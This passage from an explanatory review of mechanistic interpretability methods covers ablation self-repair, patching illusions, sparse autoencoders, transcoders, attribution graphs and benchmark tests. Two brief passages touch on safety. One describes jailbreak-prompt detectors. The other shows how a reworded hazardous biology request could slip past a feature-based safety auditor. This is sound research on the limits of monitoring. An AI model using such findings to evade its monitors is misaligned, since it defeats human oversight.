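where $\Delta\mathrm{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Rushing and Nanda found it in several families of models, but it was very uneven. For the same head it might be nearly absent on one token and complete on another, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Researchers therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor.

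Perhaps 30% of this compensation does not involve any other component taking over. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which one head supplies 0.5. If nothing else changed, removing the head would lower the logit to 9.5. But if the stream also shrinks enough to scale the rest up by 2%, the logit is 9.69, and the head appears to have contributed only 0.31.

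McGrath and colleagues use a toy example to show why an ablation alone cannot reveal what a component was doing. One component adds a number to the output. In the first version, a later component always subtracts whatever the first adds, so the first has no net effect. In the second version, the later component adds the number only if the first is missing. Ablating the first component leaves the output unchanged in both versions, even though in the second version it normally supplies the number.

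A small total effect is therefore poor evidence that a component is unimportant. McGrath and colleagues suggest that more important components are more likely to have backups. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by measuring direct effects, freezing later components so that they cannot compensate, or ablating several components at once. Compensation is also usually incomplete, so ablation still gives some indication of which components matter.

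It is unclear why models repair themselves, since nobody ablates them in normal use. Part of the reason may be that layers adjust to one another even without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse some of what the previous layer just added. The next layer opposed a contribution less when they scaled it down, and sometimes partly restored it when they removed it entirely. They caution that the restoration could have a different cause.

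### The dispute over dormant pathways

Concepts seldom correspond neatly to a whole layer or head, so researchers often patch only one direction in a component's activations. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the amounts of it in the activations on inputs $A$ and $B$, then patching from $A$ into $B$ gives

$$\mathrm{act}_B^{\text{patched}} = \mathrm{act}_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

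Distributed alignment search (DAS), a popular method, trains the direction $v$ until patching along it produces the output researchers would expect if $v$ carried the concept. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue that such a search can find a direction that produces this output only because patching activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

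To see how, suppose an activation has two numbers and is (1, 0) on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and (−1, 0) on "The Colosseum is in". Later layers don't use the first number. A positive second number would push the answer towards "Paris" and a negative one towards "Rome", but it is zero on both prompts. If researchers copy the whole activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, they get (1, 0) and the answer is still "Rome". The model evidently doesn't use this part of the network to determine the city.

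Now suppose they patch only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then $p_A - p_B = \sqrt{2}$, and the patched activation is $(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$. The second number is positive, so the model answers "Paris". The diagonal combines the first number, which tracks the city but doesn't affect the answer, with the second, which affects the answer without tracking the city. Someone who saw only that the answer changed might conclude that the model stores the city along the diagonal.

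Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". DAS found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. DAS did work in the residual stream, where the researchers used it to find a direction for the same information and confirmed with further experiments that the model used that direction.

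Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that even sensible explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions found in practice resulted from how those researchers had trained and evaluated their directions.

In the toy example, patching along the other diagonal, $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (0, −1) and pushes the answer towards "Rome", so one could also say that the activation carries the city along both diagonals and that their effects normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is mathematically equivalent to the first. They reject it because, given their results, it would require nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components to contain such a perfectly balanced pair, which they find implausible. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about what networks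 are likely to learn, not on the patching result.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a practical test that does not depend on the choice of description. It starts from the odd fact that changing a learned direction often affects the output more than copying the whole state does. On one benchmark, the typical score for DAS was two to three times that of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when effects are roughly proportional to the changes that cause them, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy example, one diagonal contributes +1 and the other −1, for a total of 0. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect.

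They then trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the entire input, instead of using its usual objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. Most of the excess disappeared, and at the last state before the output this held across fourteen models. This result supports Makelov and colleagues' warning that a successful patch does not prove that researchers have found the model's own variable. It also suggests that the excess comes largely from training the directions. Comparing a learned direction with whole-state patching at the same place requires no further training and would expose many of these cases, though a low score for the whole state could still hide real contributions that cancel each other out.

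### Activations that the model never produces

In the toy example, the model only produces (1, 0) and (−1, 0) on its own, but the intervention produced (0, 1). A model's response to a state it never normally enters may reveal little about how it normally works. Most interventions raise this concern to some degree. Zeroing a neuron that always stays near 2.5, as in Yavuz's first study, is an obvious case. Rushing and Nanda found that zero ablation could disturb the rescaling of the residual stream so much that removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

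Patching uses values that the model really produced, but combines them with values from a different input. Avoiding this mixture requires replacing everything at once. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that replacing a layer's output at every token position gives exactly the output for the other input, provided the two inputs line up. That state is natural, but researchers learn nothing about where in the layer the relevant information was. To locate it more precisely, they have to risk creating an unnatural state.

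Tanyel and Ayvaz cite 2026 work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can indeed push a network's states outside their usual range and activate hidden pathways. The results of Patrawala and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. When they amplified a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, but its ability to do so began to decline once the contribution exceeded about twice its normal size. Other researchers have had to amplify a feature to as much as ten times its highest observed value to change a model's behaviour reliably. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the amplification has to be that strong to overcome the next layer's correction. If so, the resulting behaviour partly reflects the failure of the model's normal corrections.

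If the goal is to make a model more polite, it does not matter much whether the changed activations are natural, as long as the intervention works and has no bad side effects. But unnatural activations are a serious problem for a claim about how the model normally computes an answer. Such a claim is more credible if the effect also appears with small changes and with values taken from similar inputs.

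### Different mechanisms within one task

Researchers usually look for a circuit by running a model on hundreds of examples of a task, estimating how much each connection contributes to the answers, and averaging the estimates. They keep the top-ranked connections, ablate the rest, and check whether the model still does the task. A common score for this is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

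where $m(G)$ is the margin of the full model, $m(C)$ the margin with only the circuit intact, and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin with the circuit ablated too. If these are 4, 3.2 and −4, faithfulness is 7.2/8, or 0.9.

Averaging makes sense only if the model handles all the examples in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether faithfulness would reveal a violation of this assumption. They mixed equal parts of addition and a box-tracking task, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on boxes, and the circuit for boxes scored only 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the tasks differently. Yet the single circuit found from the mixture scored 0.92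 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Most of its connections were also in at least one of the separate circuits. A researcher who did not know the data was mixed could have taken this circuit for one mechanism.

The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that differed in wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Of 136 pairs of variants across three models, the circuits transferred in both directions for only 43, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit for recalling the first item in a list of boxes scored 0.93 on that item but 0.27 on the eighth.

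The 7 pairs that failed to transfer in either direction are the clearest evidence that a model uses different mechanisms for the same task. One-way transfer is more ambiguous, because the circuit for a harder variant may contain the circuit for an easier one. About three-quarters of the pairs came from the box task, while all nine pairs for completing repeated sequences transferred both ways, so the problem probably varies a lot between tasks. The ranking of connections is also imprecise. The circuit from the mixture did better on boxes than the circuit from boxes alone, which scored 0.60, so some of the failures to transfer could come from the search rather than from the model.

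Rai and colleagues propose first grouping examples by which connections seem to matter for each, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ, and test them by checking how well each group's circuit works on the other groups' examples.

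## Replacing parts of a model with readable approximations

Neurons, attention heads and layers are convenient to intervene on because the architecture already divides the model into them, but they seldom correspond to single concepts. For neurons, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition, the overlapping of features, as a likely reason.

An activation with only two numbers can show how superposition might work. Suppose a model has to record three features in it. It can give each feature its own direction, with 120 degrees between them:

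$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87).$$

A later layer checks for a feature by multiplying the activation by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding up the products. If only $f_1$ is present, the activation is (1, 0), and the check gives 1 for $f_1$ and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative results to zero leaves only $f_1$. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together, but if all three are present, their directions add up to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Each of the three features changes the activation's first number, so a researcher who studied that number alone would think it responded to three unrelated things.

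If features overlap in this way, researchers have a reason to look for directions instead of reading individual neurons. They train a second network to find the directions, then interpret that network in place of the original.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} \approx h.$$

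Each number in $z$ is the strength of one feature. The function $\phi$ sets most of them to zero, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. One autoencoder for GPT-2 turns 768 numbers into 24,576 possible features, of which about 74 are active at a time. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write the quantity that training minimises as

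$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(z).$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. The experimenter chooses $\alpha$, and so decides how much accuracy to give up to use fewer features. Some designs instead keep only the $k$ strongest features.

In the example above, suppose the encoder and the decoder both use the three directions. The autoencoder then reconstructs (1, 0) perfectly. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both present, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), the encoder gives each feature a strength of 0.5, and the decoder returns (0.25, 0.43). The autoencoder has identified the right features but lost half the activation. The missing part, $h - \hat{h}$, is the error term.

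Researchers label the features afterwards, usually by having a language model summarise the texts on which each one is active.

A sparse autoencoder describes what an activation contains but not how the model computed it. A transcoder imitates the computation of an MLP layer. It takes the same input $h'$ as the layer and tries to produce the same output:

$$\mathrm{TC}(h') = W_{\text{dec}}\,\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h' + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

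Researchers can then trace how features in one layer contribute to features in later ones, which is what they need for a circuit.

### From features to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues, at Anthropic, used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later MLP as well. If $a_k$ holds the feature strengths at layer $k$, the reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

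$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a_k .$$

With a trained transcoder, they build an attribution graph for one prompt as follows:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record which features are active.
2. At every layer and token they add an error node, equal to the difference between the true MLP output and $\hat{y}_\ell$. With these corrections, the stand-in gives exactly the model's output on this prompt.
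3. They freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values on the prompt. The input to each feature is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes.
4. They calculate each contribution as $A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight connecting it to the target.
5. They remove the nodes and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and costs about 20% of the behaviour explained.
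6. They group similar features by hand, label the groups, and test the resulting account by intervening on the original model.

One prompt in the study by Lindsey and colleagues is "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Suppose a "Dallas" feature has a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 1.5. If other features contribute 0.7 and an error node contributes 0.3, the total input to "Texas" is 2.5. The sum is exact, but nobody can explain the 0.3. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a researcher tracing the computation backwards has to stop there.

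The real graph had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a more direct shortcut. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". Changes in the output are the best evidence for such an account. The effect of one feature on another can be weaker evidence, because the interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph.

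According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models.

### How much the approximation misses

Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. Their largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 active per token.

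Errors of this size add up over many layers. When the researchers replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the transcoder and left out the error corrections, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's for only 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would probably be higher for ordinary text.

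The error nodes guarantee that the stand-in matches the model perfectly on the prompt under study, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way. To test whether they do, the researchers made the same change in both and compared the results. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and it grew considerably over further layers. The graphs were better at ranking effects, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the model.

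Sometimes the error nodes hide nearly everything of interest. In one test, Claude refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not determine what led to the refusal.

Because the method freezes attention, its graphs also leave out why the model moved information from one place to another, and the error nodes do not capture this gap. When Claude correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature active at option B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added an account of attention patterns to the graphs.

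Lindsey and colleagues estimated that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and this estimate reflects all these problems. It is a rough judgement by the people who built the tool, on prompts they chose, and by "satisfying" they did not mean complete.

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could give a wrong account of how a model works. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated one another. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed them into features at layer 1. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the model really does build up the signal step by step. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* describes a toy model with known workings in which such transcoders can rewrite a multi-step computation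 as a sum of one-step computations that behaves identically. The usual penalty on active features can encourage this, because the rewritten version may need fewer of them.

Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues studied how Claude adds two-digit numbers, where they could plot each feature's response to all 10,000 possible sums. The plots revealed mistakes in labels they had based on text examples. For instance, they had labeled a feature as representing any sum that ends in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Most concepts cannot be checked this completely, and the researchers expect labels for something like refusal to be much worse.

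### Whether two dictionaries contain the same features

If a dictionary lists the features that a model uses, training it again should produce roughly the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They paired the features of the two dictionaries as well as possible and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

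Autoencoders trained separately on the same model share only some of their features. The proportion was 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and 42% for those with about 33,000 on the much smaller Pythia 160M. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear, accurate labels, so a single autoencoder misses features that people would find meaningful. Larger autoencoders agreed less, and an older design that penalises total feature strength agreed more than the newer one that keeps the $k$ strongest features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of the model's true features.

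Gerasimov and colleagues report less discouraging results. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every autoencoder, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to spelling, punctuation or fragments of words. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to make up for their lower frequency, still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

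The individual directions of the unstable features varied between dictionaries, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. Similarly, a location on a map can be given by its distances north and east or by its distances north-east and north-west, and neither pair of directions is more correct. Researchers may therefore be able to agree on the region these features cover without agreeing on how to divide it into concepts.

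Better training makes sparse autoencoders more consistent with one another. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) reports a consistency score of 0.80 with suitable design choices, and *Aligned Training* (2026) improves consistency by forcing each feature's encoder and decoder directions to match. But consistent autoencoders could still make the same mistake. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from known features and found that three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them, while explaining about 71% of the variance. Convincing feature labels are also weak evidence, since automatic labelling gives autoencoders similar scores whether the network they are trained on has learned weights or random ones.

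A dictionary may also divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completed with the word "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. Features became more specific as the researchers enlarged the transcoder, so adding features to reduce the error can make a general concept harder to find.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

An imperfect dictionary might still be good enough for practical work. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of this. They trained detectors to spot harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the detectors on different datasets and jailbreaks from those used in training.

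On the new prompts, the linear probe outperformed detectors built from sparse autoencoder features. The team had expected the opposite, because a detector that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than a probe that can use every number in the activation. The probe scored above 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is a perfect ranking. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on prompts similar to the training data but distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

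One possible reason is that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would do poorly on this test. But the team also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reconstructions, which removes the restriction to a few features. These probes scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than probes on the original activations, and almost the same on familiar ones. The error term therefore contained some information that mattered for the task, and a test on familiar data would not have shown this loss.

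The autoencoders did help the team find a fault in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected this fault before training the linear probes, so the comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also detect such faults.

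The DeepMind team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as one tool among others. Peng, Movva and colleagues reply in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that autoencoders may be less effective for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. This fits the question-mark example, and the division of labour is sensible because a probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. But checking that a model has no dangerous concepts requires a nearly complete dictionary, not just a tool that sometimes finds surprising things.

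### Rewording a sentence

Ladner and Althoff tested how far the features change when a sentence is reworded. They took sentences from Wikipedia, picked a word with several meanings in each, and compared the 20 strongest features at that word before and after rewording the text. They used three levels of paraphrase:

- Minor: one content word changes to a synonym from a standard dictionary database.
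- Medium: every content word before the chosen word changes to a synonym.
- Major: a language model rewrites the sentence but keeps the chosen word.

They scored the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either:

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If two lists of 20 features share 10, they contain 30 distinct features in total, so the index is 10/30, or 0.33. The index is 1 for identical lists.

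These are the overlaps for five families of models, averaged over each model's layers:

| Model | Stand-in | Minor | Medium | Major |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
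| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features stayed on the list, and 0.13 means about 5. The paper also reports reductions of 73% for minor paraphrases and 95% for major ones, but these are for the worst layer of the GPT-2 autoencoder, which did much worse than most other layers.

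The scores describe the worst case rather than a typical paraphrase. For each sentence, Ladner and Althoff found the highest and lowest value that each number in the activations took across all its paraphrases. They then searched within those ranges for the activations that changed the list of features the most. If two paraphrases gave (1, 5) and (2, 3), the search could also try (1, 3), which neither produced. With hundreds of numbers, most of the combinations the search could try do not come from any actual sentence.

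The same is true of the paper's most striking example, a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Replacing "someone" with "somebody" is a permitted change. The search found an activation of Gemma 2 2B, within the range that such changes span, at which all four biology-related features dropped out of the top eight. A safety auditor who relied on those features would have missed the request. This is a good reason not to rely on them against a determined attacker, but it does not show that an ordinary synonym would have the same effect.

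A high overlap would not be enough either. A stand-in that always listed the same features would score a perfect 1 and be useless. Ladner and Althoff therefore also put limits on the difference between the stand-in and the model. They call an autoencoder δ-equivalent to the model if

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{SAE}(h) \rVert_\infty \leq \delta$$

for every activation $h$ in the permitted range. The expression on the left is the largest error in any single number. In the earlier example with (0.5, 0.87) and (0.25, 0.43), it is about 0.43.

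Nobody can check every activation in a continuous range, so the researchers calculated a lower and an upper bound on the worst error. The lower bound is the largest error they found by searching for bad cases. For the upper bound, a program carries the whole range through the calculation, and at each step it computes a region that is certain to contain every possible result. For the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the worst error for the median sentence was between 0.055 and 0.225 under minor paraphrases, and between about 0.19 and 1.9 under major ones.

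In GPT-2, the upper bound for the autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1, about as large as the changes that the rewording caused in the model's own activations. In later layers both bounds rose, arguably so far that the features no longer support a meaningful interpretation. The rise in the lower bound shows that the approximation itself got worse, and that the increase was not due only to overly cautious estimates by the program.

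The researchers then retrained the GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the region of possible errors. This produced the 90% reduction in the upper bound, and the average number of active features fell from 74 to 14. The reconstruction of the original sentences became slightly worse. The bound was still large. For the median sentence, it allowed an error of about 50 in a single number, although the paraphrases had moved no number by more than about 0.7 from the middle of its range. When the researchers allowed only very small changes to the activations, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30.

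Retraining did little to stabilize the features, and only two or three of the top 20 were certain to stay on the list. Ladner and Althoff suggest that the instability comes from the model itself, since its next-token prediction changed on 21% of the minor paraphrases. This caveat considerably weakens the overlap scores as evidence against the stand-ins, because a faithful stand-in should change when the model does. The error bounds are better evidence that the stand-ins are inaccurate, because they compare the stand-in with the model on the same activation, so the caveat does not affect them.

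The bounds apply to one layer at a time. Ladner and Althoff have a plan for combining them into a guarantee for the whole model, but the ranges they can currently handle are too small for this. They also point out that an accurate approximation could still lack a feature for something unsafe.

### Training the model itself to be sparse

Researchers can instead train a model that is simple enough to read without an approximation. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code and forced nearly all the weights to be zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread a concept over many neurons.

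The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP computes two values at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the model's choice. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It did the task almost perfectly when the researchers fixed everything else in the model at its average value, and there was no error term.

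Another circuit tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Predicting a new failure is a much harder test of a circuit than explaining behaviour that researchers have already seen.

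These were small models and easy tasks, though, and the researchers picked the circuits they explained in detail for their apparent simplicity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examined individual weights without choosing a task first. A language model wrote a short description of the contexts in which each weight mattered. A description passed if the contexts it covered accounted for at least three-quarters of the effect of removing the weight and the contexts it excluded accounted for no more than a quarter. On new text, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably, as did 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helped, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable short description, and a description of when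 a weight matters does not explain what it does.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. They suggest building sparse models up to about the level of GPT-3 and looking for the same mechanisms in larger, ordinary models.

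They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. But each bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so applying the method to an existing model reintroduces an approximation whose errors researchers have to measure.

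## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Even an accurate stand-in can lead to a wrong explanation, and researchers have no correct explanation of a large language model to compare it with. They therefore also test their methods on systems whose workings are known because people designed them or recorded how they altered them. If a method misses the known answer, or gives much the same result when there is nothing to find, its results on a language model deserve less trust.

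### A microprocessor running video games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari game console. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed all the connections among its 3,510 transistors, so a simulator could report the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording studied the start-up phases of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours".

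Students of electrical engineering learn how a microprocessor works. It reads an instruction from memory and decodes it, which switches on other parts, such as registers that hold numbers and an arithmetic unit that adds them. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would produce this kind of description.

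"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first removed transistors one at a time from a simulated processor that ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games from starting, while removing any one of another 1,565 stopped none of them. Each of the remaining 385 was needed by only one or two of the games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, and are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor".

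Recordings from the intact chip were no more helpful:

- A few transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel had a certain brightness. None of the five that the researchers present is directly related to brightness.
- Average activity in different regions showed rhythms much like those in brain recordings. On the chip they are by-products of the computation.
- A test of whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's (Granger causality) correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which stores results. In Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction.
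- When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns over time, some patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

Some of these findings are true, but no analysis revealed the adder or the cycle of reading and carrying out instructions.

A chip is arguably a poor model of a brain. A small team designed it, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording accept this, but reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and is open to any experiment. They also concede that games were a crude choice of task, and that removing transistors might have taught them more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as addition.

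Another weakness of the comparison with language models is that the rules of each game are in software that the chip reads from memory, so no study of the transistors alone could find them. A language model's weights contain what it has learned, so some of its components may well be specific to a subject. Researchers can also patch in activations from a carefully matched prompt, which is more informative than removing a part. The study is therefore weak evidence that circuits in language models are impossible to find, but much better evidence that a researcher can find readable signals, selective units and essential parts in a system and still not know how it works.

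### Networks compiled from known programs

A closer test uses a transformer whose algorithm someone wrote. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into transformer weights. One example program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, one component marks each "x" with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head averages the marks. After "x a x x", the output is 3/4. A method for finding circuits should pick out only these two components.

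Compiled networks are unrealistic because most of their weights are zero and each variable has its own direction. For InterpBench (2024), Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues instead trained transformers to imitate known programs, including their responses to interventions. If swapping a variable between two inputs changes the program's answer from 3/4 to 1/2, swapping the matching component's activations has to change the network's answer in the same way. Swapping a component with no counterpart in the program should have no effect.

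The weights of these networks look more like those of ordinary networks, and the researchers still know the circuit. But the training discourages the backups and self-repair that make ablations of ordinary models hard to interpret, so a method can succeed here without being tested on one of its main difficulties.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) combines an InterpBench network with ordinary language models. In one test, methods must locate a variable that the researchers specified in advance. Directions trained with distributed alignment search did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. The test somewhat favours distributed alignment search, because it scores methods by the effects of interventions, and that method trains its directions to produce those effects.

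### Networks that have learned nothing

A method should also find less when there is less to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each of 100 features sampled from each autoencoder, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated that feature.

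In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained original. The gap between trained and random networks was larger for small models. Replacing the encoding of each input token with fresh noise lowered the scores to nearly chance, so the scoring method itself was not at fault.

Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. A random network still gives each word a consistent pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "river". The description "the word river" will be accurate, but it describes only the text and not anything the network has learned.

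The result means that a good average score for feature descriptions is evidence of learned computation only if a random network scores clearly worse. Successful interventions are less open to this doubt, because a random network has no sensible behaviour to change. Autoencoders may still find learned structure, since Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

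### Models with planted secrets

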